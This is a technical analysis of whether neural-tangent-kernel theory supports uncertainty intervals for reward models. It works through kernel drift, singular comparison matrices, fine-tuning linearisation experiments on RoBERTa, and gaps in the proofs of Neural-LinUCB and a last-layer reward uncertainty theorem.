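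They conclude that at any finite width, the empirical kernel differs from the NTK by at least $\lambda_0/(2n^2)$ at some time and for some pair of inputs. For $\lambda_0=0.1$ and $n=1{,}000$ examples, this bound is only $5\times10^{-8}$. It also assumes unlimited training time. For a fixed training time, the kernel of a wide enough network still stays close to its initial value.

Yu and colleagues trained a network with biases and three hidden layers of 2,000 units on six evenly spaced points on a circle, with alternating labels that the first-layer kernel without biases can't fit. The outputs at all six points kept growing over 10,000 epochs, and the kernel moved away from its initial values. In a network trained for 100,000 epochs to tell odd digits from even ones, the kernel values they tracked also diverged. They say that the kernel appears to go to infinity, but that they have not proved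 it.

The Bradley–Terry loss is also a logistic loss, so if a reward model can fit every comparison, its kernel may drift in the same way unless the developer penalises the parameters.

### Why a large smallest eigenvalue is not always good

A large $\lambda_0$ makes the width condition easier to meet, but it also means the contexts all differ from one another, so the reward for one gives little information about the reward for the next. This explains how Deb and colleagues could make NeuralUCB's regret bound grow at least linearly with the number of rounds $T$.

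Write $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix of all $N$ contexts and $a_i$ for the component of the list of true rewards along the $i$th eigenvector. The regret bound grows with two quantities,

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^N\ln\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda}\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda S^2\ge2\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_i}\,a_i^2 .$$

An eigenvalue that is large compared with the penalty $\lambda$ adds to $D$, and a small one adds to $\lambda S^2$ if the rewards vary along its eigenvector. When every $a_i$ is at least some constant, no choice of eigenvalues or penalty keeps both $D$ and $\lambda S^2$ small. Deb and colleagues first describe such rewards as being at 45 degrees to every eigenvector, which is impossible in more than two dimensions, but their remark after the proof states the condition in terms of components, and rewards can meet it in that form.

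The regret bound can be large even when the algorithm's actual regret is zero. If each of 1,000 rounds offers two options and every true reward is 1/2, the regret is zero because no option is better than any other. But if the gradient features of all 2,000 contexts are perpendicular with length 1, $S$ has to be at least 31.6. The part of the regret bound that contains $S$ is then about 335,000 with $\lambda=1$ and about 570,000 with $\lambda=1{,}000$.

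Deb and colleagues also show that the effective dimension is at least $N\ln(1+\lambda_0/\lambda)/\ln(1+N/\lambda)$. If $\lambda_0$ stayed at 0.1 with $\lambda=1$, the effective dimension would be at least 103 for 10,000 contexts and 6,900 for a million. Bounds that contain the effective dimension are useful only when many eigenvalues are small, and that is when the width condition is hardest to meet. Deb and colleagues prove a regret bound for their own algorithms that avoids the effective dimension and grows like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, but it still assumes a positive definite kernel matrix.

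### Comparisons that form a cycle

Reward models learn from comparisons, so the matrix that governs their training is not the one for single responses. The feature vector for a comparison of $A$ with $B$ is $\phi(A)-\phi(B)$, and the kernel value for two comparisons is

$$K(A,A')-K(A,B')-K(B,A')+K(B,B').$$

Suppose people compare $A$ with $B$, $B$ with $C$, and $C$ with $A$. The three feature vectors add up to zero:

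$$\big(\phi(A)-\phi(B)\big)+\big(\phi(B)-\phi(C)\big)+\big(\phi(C)-\phi(A)\big)=0.$$

If $\mathbf M$ is the comparison matrix and $c=(1,1,1)$, then $c^\top\mathbf M c$ is the squared length of this sum, so $\mathbf M$ is singular for every kernel.

Reversing a comparison only changes the sign of its feature vector, so a complete triple gives a singular matrix even when the preferences are perfectly consistent. A second rating of the same pair also makes the matrix singular. If a person ranks four responses and the developer turns the ranking into all six pairs, at most three of the six feature vectors can be independent. With nine responses there are 36 pairs, and at least 28 eigenvalues are zero.

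Data with exactly two responses per prompt and no repeated texts contain no cycles. For such data, if the smallest eigenvalue of the single-response matrix is $\lambda_0$, that of the comparison matrix is at least $2\lambda_0$. Near-duplicates are still a problem, because a comparison of the two inputs 0.01 radians apart has a kernel value of only 0.0032 with itself.

A singular comparison matrix violates the assumption as the theorems state it, but some of the consequences are harmless. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward differences around any cycle add up to zero, so a function can still represent them if the single-response matrix is positive definite. However, a reward model can no longer fit every possible set of labels. If $A$ beat $B$, $B$ beat $C$ and $C$ beat $A$, the model minimizes the total loss by giving all three the same reward, and that loss is $3\ln2$, or about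 2.08.

Extra comparisons are also useful even when they make the matrix singular. For example, suppose three responses $A$, $B$ and $C$ have perpendicular features of length 1, with numerical labels and a penalty of 0.1. Comparing only $A$ with $B$ reduces the variance of their reward difference from 2 to 0.095. Adding the comparisons of $A$ with $C$ and $B$ with $C$ reduces it further, to 0.065. A developer who removed comparisons to make the matrix positive definite would discard information.

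### What regularisation repairs

Adding a penalty $\lambda$ replaces $\mathbf M$ by $\mathbf M+\lambda I$, whose smallest eigenvalue is at least $\lambda$, so the inverse in the variance formula always exists, with or without cycles. The regularised design matrix that papers on reward models build from embeddings is invertible for the same reason. The interval for kernel ridge regression does not need positive definiteness if the true function has a norm below the assumed bound, because that assumption already provides a representing function.

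Even with the penalty, the interval can miss the true value if the norm bound is wrong. In the example with one labelled input and its near-duplicate, a penalty of 0.1 and a norm bound of 2 give an interval from 0.24 to 1.42 for the near-duplicate, whose true value is 0. The finite-width conditions also still depend on $\lambda_0$, as the proof for NeuralUCB shows. To apply that proof to comparisons with cycles, a developer would have to rework it, for example by using the smallest nonzero eigenvalue in place of $\lambda_0$.

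A penalty can also make a quantity look measured when the data contain no information about it. Comparisons among the three perpendicular responses can't reveal their average reward, however many are collected. As comparisons accumulate, the variance of each reward difference goes to zero, but the variance of $A$'s own reward never falls below a third of its prior value. That third comes entirely from the prior the penalty implies, so an interval for a single response's score depends on a choice that comparisons can't test.

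## Whether fine-tuning a language model is close to kernel regression

Pretraining changes the kernel, but kernel-based intervals for a reward model could still be valid if the kernel hardly changes during fine-tuning, the further training on a specific task. This requires fine-tuning to act like kernel regression with the kernel computed at the pretrained weights.

### Transformers with random weights

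Two theorems extend the NTK limit to transformers. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, proved that the empirical NTK of a randomly initialised network converges to a non-random kernel as its widths grow, for practically any architecture. Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, proved that the kernel stays constant during training for the same architectures.

Yang and Littwin write the whole training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied to each unit separately, then track the distribution of the units' values instead of the individual weights. One training step changes each unit's value by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width, so the total change over a fixed number of steps goes to zero as $n$ grows. The calculation is difficult because a hidden weight matrix carries signals forward and its transpose carries gradients back, and it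 has to account for the correlation between the two after the first update.

The theorem assumes that the initial weights are independent Gaussian draws and that the network uses the NTK scaling. It also holds the architecture, the depth, the data and the number of training steps fixed while the width grows. It gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't show how close a model with a 4,096-dimensional embedding is to the limit.

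The theorem does not cover pretrained weights, because they depend on one another and on the training text. We can still compute the kernel at these weights, but the theorem does not imply that it stays constant during fine-tuning. Treating pretraining and fine-tuning as one long run from random weights doesn't help either, because pretraining does not change the features in the kernel limit.

### When pretrained weights need only a small change

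Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, look for a different reason why fine-tuning might be kernel-like. Papers on reward-model uncertainty cite this work to justify the kernel assumption. It defines kernel behaviour by two properties. The first is linearisation, which means that each training step changes the output by about as much as the gradient predicts:

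$$f(x;\theta_t)-f(x;\theta_{t-1})\approx\nabla f(x;\theta_{t-1})^\top(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}).$$

The other is fixed features, which means that $\nabla f(x;\theta_t)\approx\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ throughout training, where $\theta_0$ now stands for the pretrained weights.

The argument depends on prompts. RoBERTa, the model used in the experiments, was pretrained to fill in missing words. To classify a film review, a developer can append "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The task then resembles pretraining, so a good model may solve much of it before any fine-tuning.

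Malladi and colleagues state this in their theorem using the output derivative $\chi$, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. For the squared loss, $\chi$ is the remaining error. For a choice between two labels with the logistic loss, its size is one minus the probability the model gives the correct label. They assume that $\chi$ at the pretrained weights goes to zero for every example in the task as the model gets wider. If the outputs also stay bounded and training can still change them, fine-tuning has both properties in the limit. They show that in a simple linear network, a training step changes the output by an amount of order $\chi$, with a nonlinear correction of order $\chi^2$, so the correction becomes negligible when $\chi$ is small.

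The small network from the discussion of mean-field scaling shows the same effect. Training keeps $K^2-4f^2$ constant at any width, so making the network wider would not reduce the change in the kernel. Suppose pretraining has moved the output from 0 to 1 and the kernel from 2 to 2.83. Fine-tuning would then raise the kernel by 5%, to 2.97, if it moved the output to 1.1, and by 58%, to 4.47, if it moved the output to 2.

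The assumption about $\chi$ is hard to verify. Malladi and colleagues compared two sizes of RoBERTa, with embeddings of 768 and 1,024 entries, on nine tasks. The average derivative was lower in the larger model on four tasks, the same on two and higher on three. This provides little support for the assumption, though the larger model is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

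### A different kernel for Adam

The NTK describes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Early in training with a small learning rate, this is close to using only the sign of each gradient entry. If training has kernel behaviour, a step on $x'$ then changes the output on $x$ in proportion to

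$$K_{\rm sign}(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla f(x';\theta_0)\big).$$

This kernel is not symmetric. Suppose a model with two parameters has gradient $(3,1)$ on response $A$ and $(1,-2)$ on response $B$. Their NTK value is 1 in either order. With sign-based steps, the value is 2 for the effect of $B$ on $A$ and −1 for the effect of $A$ on $B$. A covariance has to be symmetric, so we can't put this kernel into the posterior variance formula. Malladi and colleagues also test a symmetric version that takes signs on both sides, and it usually predicts about as well, but deriving the kernel from the training steps gives the asymmetric one.

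The derivation covers only early training. Malladi and colleagues cite Littwin and Yang's result that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large. Using the ordinary NTK to compute an interval for a reward model trained with Adam therefore adds another approximation, even if the features stay fixed.

### Results on 14 tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, on 14 text-classification tasks. For each task, they drew five small training sets with 16 or 64 examples per label. They compared fine-tuning the model with a prompt to kernel regression, whose output they could add to the pretrained model's. The table gives average scores for plain gradient descent with 64 examples per label. The scores are accuracies, except for the last two tasks, which use F1, a combination of precision and recall.

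| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews, two labels | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| SST-5, film reviews, five labels | 45.8 | 46.0 |
| MR, film reviews | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| CR, customer reviews | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| MPQA, opinion phrases | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| Subj, subjective or objective | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| TREC, type of question | 93.2 | 77.8 |
| AG News, topic | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| MNLI, whether one text implies another | 68.7 | 60.4 |
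| SNLI, the same for image captions | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| QNLI, whether a text answers a question | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| RTE, whether one text implies another | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 82.8 | 79.2 |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 69.2 | 66.4 |

Malladi and colleagues count a task as solved if the kernel reaches 90% of the fine-tuned model's score. They report that it consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, although the averages in this table put only 11 above 90%. They also report that fine-tuning behaved like a kernel on eight tasks, and consistently did not on TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA. On AG News the kernel predicted well, but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave like a kernel. They suggest that fine-tuning with a small learning rate would have solved AG News in the kernel regime, and that the learning rate with the best accuracy was too large to stay in that regime.

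They attribute most of the failures to unnatural prompts. The TREC prompt was little more than a blank and a colon, and the MNLI and SNLI prompts put "Maybe" between the two texts, which produced ungrammatical sentences. When the prompt text was removed from SST-2, leaving only the blank, the kernel's accuracy with 16 examples per label fell from 88.3% to 78.3%, while fine-tuning still reached 88.1%.

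Good kernel predictions show that the gradient features can solve a task, but fine-tuning might solve it another way. Malladi and colleagues therefore also put the fine-tuned parameters into the model's first-order Taylor expansion around the pretrained parameters and measured its accuracy. These figures are for Adam with 64 examples per label.

| Task | Pretrained | Linearised | Fine-tuned | Share of improvement recovered |
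|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
| SST-5 | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% |

Malladi and colleagues counted fine-tuning as kernel behaviour if the linearised model recovered at least 50% of the improvement and the average relative change of the kernel's entries was below 2. They chose both thresholds by hand and encourage readers to look at the underlying numbers. The thresholds are lenient for building uncertainty intervals. A kernel whose entries all grew to 2.9 times their initial size would pass the second threshold, although the noise-free standard deviations computed from it would be 1.7 times as large. Most of the measured changes were between 0.1 and 1.5, which is still far from constant.

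A small change in the kernel didn't guarantee a good linear approximation either. On SNLI with 64 examples per label, the kernel from plain gradient descent changed by 0.75 on average, compared with 0.97 on SST-5. Yet the linearised model recovered much less of the improvement on SNLI than on SST-5, at least when training used Adam.

None of these experiments measured the coverage of intervals. They compared predictions mainly by accuracy, which depends only on which label scores highest. If a reward model scores response $A$ 2 points above response $B$ and its linear copy scores $A$ 0.2 points above $B$, both rank $A$ higher, but their reward differences are 1.8 apart, and an interval would have to include that error.

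### A new output layer

A reward model usually has a new output layer instead of a prompt. Malladi and colleagues state that a task with a randomly initialised output layer can't meet the condition of their theorem. The new layer's first outputs are unrelated to the labels, however good the pretrained features are, so $\chi$ does not go to zero as width grows.

They also tested this setting from a favourable start, training the new layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model. The table shows how many points the kernel scored below fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, averaged over tasks.

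| Tasks and output | 64 examples per label | 512 examples per label |
|---|---|---|
| Eight single-text tasks, prompt | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Eight single-text tasks, new layer | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Six text-pair tasks, prompt | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Six text-pair tasks, new layer | 9.5 | 13.7 |

The text-pair tasks with a new layer are the closest to reward modelling, because a reward model has to judge whether a response suits its prompt. The kernel did worst on these tasks, and it fell further behind fine-tuning with more data. On MNLI with 512 examples per label, fine-tuning reached 77.8% and the kernel reached 57.6%. This is a reason to doubt that kernel regression describes reward-model training, although the results come from a small model and a different kind of label.

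The initial value of the new output layer also affects the kernel directly. Gradients for the earlier layers pass through this layer, so they are zero if its weights start at zero. The initial kernel then contains only the last-layer part, and the earlier layers start to contribute as the new layer's weights move away from zero. A developer who wants to test for kernel behaviour should therefore fit the new layer before computing the kernel.

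### Low-rank adapters and a penalty on distance

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, one starting at random values and the other at zero. Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent has kernel behaviour, so does LoRA, with nearly the same kernel when the rank is high enough. The kernels are close because the initial LoRA gradient is a random projection of the full gradient, and such projections roughly preserve inner products.

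At common LoRA ranks, the match can be rough. For one weight matrix and a single token, the random projection causes an input's kernel value with itself to vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/r}$ times its mean, where $r$ is the rank. This is 50% of the mean for $r=8$, and it falls to about 10% with adapters on 24 matrices that contribute equally and independently. The theorem also does not show that LoRA is close to kernel regression when full fine-tuning is not.

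In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) keep the weights close to their pretrained values with a penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, like the one in NeuralUCB. They apply it only where it doesn't work against the current reduction in the loss. For the squared loss with a constant penalty, they prove that the distance from the pretrained weights after training time $t$ is at most $C(1-e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$ for some constant $C$, so it never exceeds $C/\lambda$.

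Their bound on the difference between the outputs of the full and linearised models is less useful. It has the form

$$b\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $b$ depends on the initial error and the smoothness of the network. This grows without limit as training continues. For any positive $\lambda$ and nonzero initial error, it also stays above zero for a model that is exactly linear in its parameters, so it can't show that two models are close at the end of a long run.

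The experiments used RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned with LoRA, AdamW and the cross-entropy loss. The table shows how far the parameters moved, the distance between the outputs of the full and linearised models, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predicted probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

| Task and penalty $\lambda$ | Parameter distance | Output distance | KL divergence | Accuracy |
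|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 0.21 | 79.7 |
| CoLA, 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.14 | 79.6 |
| CoLA, 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 74.6 |
| SST-2, 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6 |
| SST-2, 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 92.4 |
| SST-2, 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2 |
| SST-2, 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3 |

CoLA tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatically acceptable. A penalty of 10 hardly affected accuracy on either task. On SST-2 it reduced the parameter distance by a factor of 7.5 but the output distance by only 17%, and a weak penalty of 0.1 gave a larger output distance than no penalty. If the KL divergence is an average per example in natural-log units, a value of 0.43 corresponds to one model predicting 95% where the other predicts about 54%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that regularised fine-tuning is close to its linearised counterpart. A strong penalty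 did help in their experiments, but the remaining difference on SST-2 would be large for an interval around a reward.

They also computed the kernel matrix for 32 training examples and found that its smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. Width conditions that contain $1/\lambda_0^4$ would therefore require extremely wide models.

Other recent papers start from the kernel description without testing it this way. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) replaces prompt-based fine-tuning with kernel regression to estimate the value of each training example without retraining the model. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) assumes, based on empirical observations, that fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that the kernel description is proved for squared loss, infinite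 width and random initialisation, while the support for it in pretrained language models is empirical.

That support is strongest for small training sets with natural prompts. Malladi and colleagues' theorem also covers decoder models, which predict the next word and are the usual starting point for reward models. But their measurements and those in the table above come from a 125-million-parameter model that fills in blanks, so we can't infer from them how linear the fine-tuning of a decoder with billions of parameters would be.

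### Reward training compared with the experiments

The table compares Malladi and colleagues' prompt experiments with a typical reward-model training run.

| | Prompt experiments | Reward model | Effect on kernel behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Scores for existing words | New linear layer | Weakens it |
| Data | 16 to 512 examples per label | Tens of thousands of comparisons | Probably weakens it |
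| Loss | Cross-entropy | Logistic loss on reward differences | Similar, but disagreement between raters violates the theorem's condition |
| Passes over the data | Up to 64 to 256 | One to several | Strengthens it |

More data generally requires the parameters to move further. In a linear model that fits every label exactly, adding an example never shortens the distance from the starting weights. In the prompt experiments, the kernel from plain gradient descent changed more with 64 examples per label than with 16 on six of the eight single-text tasks. Leaving out TREC, the average gap in accuracy also grew, from 2.3 points with 16 examples per label to 3.1 with 64 and 4.1 with 512. But the parameters may move little further if most new comparisons repeat information in earlier ones, so we can't extrapolate these numbers to 50,000 comparisons.

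The experiments used cross-entropy, which has the same form as the logistic loss when there are two labels, so the choice of loss matters less than it seems. The effect of the logistic loss on linearity changes during training. As the model learns to rank a pair correctly, the gradient from that comparison shrinks and the parameters change more slowly. Without a penalty or early stopping, however, the reward differences keep growing and can eventually take the model far from its starting point.

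Human disagreement causes a separate problem. Suppose 73% of people prefer $A$ to $B$. A reward model with exactly the right reward difference still has an output derivative of size 0.27 when $A$ wins a comparison and 0.73 when $B$ wins. Malladi and colleagues' theorem requires these derivatives to go to zero for every example, and making the model wider cannot achieve that. The opposing gradients largely cancel over many comparisons, so training may still be nearly linear, but the theorem would not explain why.

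More passes over the same data usually move the parameters further, but reward training makes fewer passes than the experiments did. Malladi and colleagues trained for 32 steps per training example with batches of two to eight, or 64 to 256 passes, and kept the best checkpoint. For two labels with 64 examples each, that is 4,096 steps. A reward model trained for two passes on 50,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 1,560 steps. The learning rate also matters, since a few large steps can change the kernel more than many small ones.

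### How to test a particular reward model

Some of these differences make the kernel description more likely to hold and others make it less likely, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to test it on the model in question. The test needs both ordinary held-out responses and responses from a policy optimised against the reward model. A few hundred responses in total would be enough to start with.

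1. Fit the new output layer with the other layers frozen, and save this checkpoint as $\theta_0$.
2. Compute the gradients of the test responses at $\theta_0$ and build their kernel matrix.
3. Train the reward model as usual. From the same checkpoint, train its linearised copy with the same comparisons, loss, optimiser and learning rate.
4. Compute the kernel matrix again at the final weights of the full model.
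5. Compare the two kernel matrices, and compare the reward differences that the two trained models predict.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 28 GB at four bytes per entry. A random sketch like Ananth and Yue's could reduce it to 10,000 numbers, or 40 kB, so storage would not be an obstacle. Training the linearised copy takes about as much compute as another fine-tuning run. Putting the full model's final parameters into the Taylor expansion, as Malladi and colleagues did, takes less. This tests whether the network is nearly linear between its initial and final weights, but training the linearised copy separately might have led to different parameters.

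When comparing the kernels, the developer should separate a uniform change in size from rotation, because a fitted scale corrects only the change in size. The developer could also compute the relative uncertainty scores with both kernels and check whether they rank the test responses in the same order.

A developer should compare the gap between the full and linearised models' predictions with the interval's width. Suppose the kernel formula gives a half-width of 0.5 for a reward difference. If the two models differ by at most 0.05, widening the half-width to 0.55 covers the error from linearisation. If they can differ by up to 0.8, the interval around the linear prediction may not contain the full model's prediction. The developer would have to repeat the comparison as the policy changes.

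## The confidence-interval theorem for reward models, step by step

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, state a confidence interval for an ordinary reward model. A developer can compute it from the last-layer embedding $e(x,y)$ of a prompt $x$ and response $y$. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that the network is infinitely wide and its NTK matrix positive definite. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it then bounds the difference between the true reward $r^*$ and the model's reward $\hat r$:

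$$|r^*(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)|\le b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}e(x,y)}+\text{const},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^N\big(e_i^ce_i^{c\top}+e_i^re_i^{r\top}\big).$$

Here $e_i^c$ and $e_i^r$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$, and $b$ is a confidence radius that depends on $\delta$ and the data. Once $M$ is inverted, computing the uncertainty for an embedding with 4,096 entries takes about 17 million multiplications, which is negligible compared with running the model. The conference version, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, has the same theorem and proof.

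The interval doesn't follow from the two assumptions, and real reward models may not satisfy them. The proof combines a formula from a bandit algorithm with an error bound for logistic regression, and neither applies to a reward model without modification.

### Neural-LinUCB

The formula comes from *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020). Their algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, resembles NeuralUCB but computes uncertainty from the last layer alone, so its design matrix $A_t$ has one row per embedding entry instead of one per parameter. Let $v$ be the weights of the last layer and $w$ those of all earlier layers. Each round has four steps.

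1. For each option, compute the embedding $e$ with the current $w$ and the upper end $e^\top v_{t-1}+\alpha_t\sqrt{e^\top A_{t-1}^{-1}e}$.
2. Pick the option with the highest upper end and observe its noisy reward.
3. Add $ee^\top$ to the design matrix, which starts as $\lambda I$, and refit $v$ by ridge regression.
4. Every $H$ rounds, retrain the earlier layers from their initial values by gradient descent on the squared error.

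The algorithm never recomputes old embeddings. Each one keeps the value it had when the algorithm picked that option, before the reward arrived.

Most of the assumptions are those of NeuralUCB: contexts of length 1 with a repeated half, mirrored initial weights, sub-Gaussian noise and a positive definite NTK matrix $\mathbf H$ for all contexts. Xu and colleagues also assume that the true last-layer weights have bounded length, and that the embedding's gradients at the initial weights differ by at most $\ell\,\|x-x'\|$ for any two contexts. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is then at most of order

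$$\alpha_T\sqrt{Td}+\frac{\ell L^3d^{5/2}\,T\,E}{m^{1/6}},\qquad E=\sqrt{(\mathbf r-\tilde{\mathbf r})^\top\mathbf H^{-1}(\mathbf r-\tilde{\mathbf r})},$$

where $d$ is the size of the embedding, $L$ the number of hidden layers and $m$ their width. $E$ is the function norm of the part of the true rewards $\mathbf r$ that the network's predictions $\tilde{\mathbf r}$ miss. The first term is the usual regret of a linear bandit, and the second is the cost of approximating the reward with a network. Xu and colleagues point out that if $E$ stays bounded, a width of $T^3$ makes the total grow like $\sqrt T$.

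This conclusion also requires $\ell$ to stay bounded as the width grows, which conflicts with positive definiteness. If the kernel matrix is positive definite, the gradient features of different contexts are at least some minimum distance apart. In the earlier first-layer example, the features of two inputs 60 degrees apart differ by 0.816. Xu and colleagues scale the network so that its gradients are $\sqrt m$ times larger, which makes the difference about 82 for 10,000 units and 816 for a million. The inputs are 1 apart, so $\ell$ must grow like $\sqrt m$. The approximation term then no longer shrinks with width, and the regret bound grows linearly in $T$ unless $E$ is small.

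In experiments on three standard data sets, Neural-LinUCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB. It was also faster, taking 783 seconds on one data set compared with 19,028 for NeuralUCB. But Xu and colleagues did not use the settings in their theorem. For an embedding with nine entries, $\nu=0.1$, $\lambda=1$ and a bound of 1 on the last-layer weights, their formula gives an $\alpha_t$ of about 2.5 by the end of the run, but they used 0.02. Their learning rate was $10^{-5}$, while the theorem requires about $10^{-34}$, up to a constant factor. The results therefore support last-layer exploration as a practical method without testing the theorem.

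### What the last layer leaves out

Zhang and colleagues borrow the following identity from Xu and colleagues' proof:

$$r^*(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top v^*+\rho(x,y),\qquad \rho(x,y)=v_0^\top\,\nabla_we(x,y;w_0)\,(w^*-w_0).$$

The first term is linear in the trained embedding. The remainder $\rho$ comes from the earlier layers, with gradients evaluated at the initial weights $(v_0,w_0)$. To bound the error, Zhang and colleagues replace the remainder with a constant, which they omit when comparing responses.

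The identity holds for any choice of $v^*$, including zero, so it is not evidence that the true reward is nearly linear in the embedding. Xu and colleagues fix $v^*$, calculate the remainder (the true reward minus the linear term) on a finite list of inputs, and solve for a $w^*$ that reproduces the remainder exactly. Positive definiteness ensures that a solution exists. The identity puts no limit on the size of the remainder.

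Infinite width doesn't make the remainder small either. As the width grows, the gradients grow like $\sqrt m$ and the distance $\|w^*-w_0\|$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, so the bound on their product stays the same. Under the conditions of Xu and colleagues' theorem, the remainder is nearly the whole reward. The mirrored weights make every embedding zero at the start, and the learning rate is so small that the embeddings stay close to zero. After 1,000 rounds, their length is of order $10^{-13}$ or less, ignoring factors that don't depend on the number of rounds.

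The bound on the remainder is proportional to $E$, which can be far larger than the remainder. Suppose the linear term misses each of 10,000 rewards by 0.1, and the gradient features are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Then $E$ is 10, which is 100 times the actual remainder of 0.1.

A uniform bound also doesn't show which responses have the larger errors. Suppose the last-layer part of the bound is 0.1 for response $A$ and 0.2 for response $B$, and the constant is 0.5. If the remainder is 0.5 for $A$ and zero for $B$, the predicted reward can be off by up to 0.6 for $A$ but only 0.2 for $B$. Dropping the constant makes $A$ look more certain than $B$. Training a policy on such scores doesn't discourage responses whose remainder is strongly negative, because neither the predicted reward nor the uncertainty score reflects the remainder.

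The finite list of inputs is also a problem because it has to include every response that the policy may later write. Zhang and colleagues let the policy write up to 512 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that allows more than $10^{2300}$ responses to each prompt, but a model with 7 billion parameters can have at most 7 billion linearly independent gradients. A network would need more than $10^{2300}$ parameters to meet the condition for every response.

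The remainder affects the fitted weights as well. When a regression on embeddings receives labels that also contain $\rho$, its estimate of $v^*$ shifts by

$$A_t^{-1}\sum_s e_s\,\rho_s .$$

Xu and colleagues include this shift in their confidence region and claim that the shift's length is at most $2Ud$ if no remainder exceeds $U$. The lemma in their 2020 version is wrong. With a one-dimensional embedding, $\lambda=1$, and 100 observations with embedding 0.1 and remainder $U$, the shift is $10U/2=5U$, above the claimed limit of $2U$. A correct bound is $U\sqrt{t/\lambda}$, which grows with the amount of data. A wider network could offset this extra factor in Xu and colleagues' proof if $\ell$ were bounded. Zhang and colleagues' proof has no term for the shift, because they treat the human choices as if the linear part alone had produced them.

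### Embeddings trained on the same labels

Zhang and colleagues bound the error in the last-layer weights using a result for generalised linear models from *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017). In a generalised linear model, the expected label is $\mu(z^\top\theta^*)$ for a known feature vector $z$ and a fixed increasing function $\mu$. Logistic regression is the case $\mu(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The error bound relies on label noise averaging out, which requires features that don't depend on that noise.

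Neural-LinUCB meets this requirement by computing each embedding before receiving the label. A reward model does not meet it when trained as in Zhang and colleagues' method, which trains the whole model for up to three epochs and then uses the final embeddings for every comparison in $M$. By then, label noise has helped shape the embeddings.

Suppose, for example, that people choose between two responses by coin toss in 10,000 comparisons, so no feature affects their choices. Each of 1,000 candidate features differs by $+1$ or $-1$ between the two responses, independently of the others. For a feature fixed in advance, logistic regression estimates the coefficient with a standard error of 0.02, so the 95% interval has a half-width of 0.04. If training instead selects the feature that best matches the labels, the estimated coefficient will be about 0.07 in size, and the interval around it will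 practically never contain the true value, zero. A neural network adjusts billions of parameters to the same labels rather than choosing from a list of features, but the standard error for fixed features can be too small for the same reason.

The proof needs both fixed features and a small remainder, and its assumptions don't provide them together. Infinite width could in principle meet the first requirement, because in the kernel regime the features barely move and so can't absorb the noise. But the earlier layers then contribute to the predictions through their gradients, and the last-layer score omits that contribution. In the two-layer example with one training input, the last layer supplied only half of an input's kernel value with itself. If training instead improves the embedding until the last layer captures nearly all of the reward, the remainder is small but the features depend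 on the labels.

### Single responses and differences

The matrix $M$ adds up the embeddings of single responses, whereas the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between them. Suppose the data consist of one comparison between responses with embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and $\lambda=0.01$. Zhang and colleagues' matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2.01&0\\0&2.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the direction $(1,0)$, the squared uncertainty score is $1/2.01$, or about 0.5. But the two responses have the same first entry, so the comparison provides no information about its weight. Building the design matrix from the difference of the two embeddings, $(0,2)$, gives

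$$M_\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&4.01\end{pmatrix},$$

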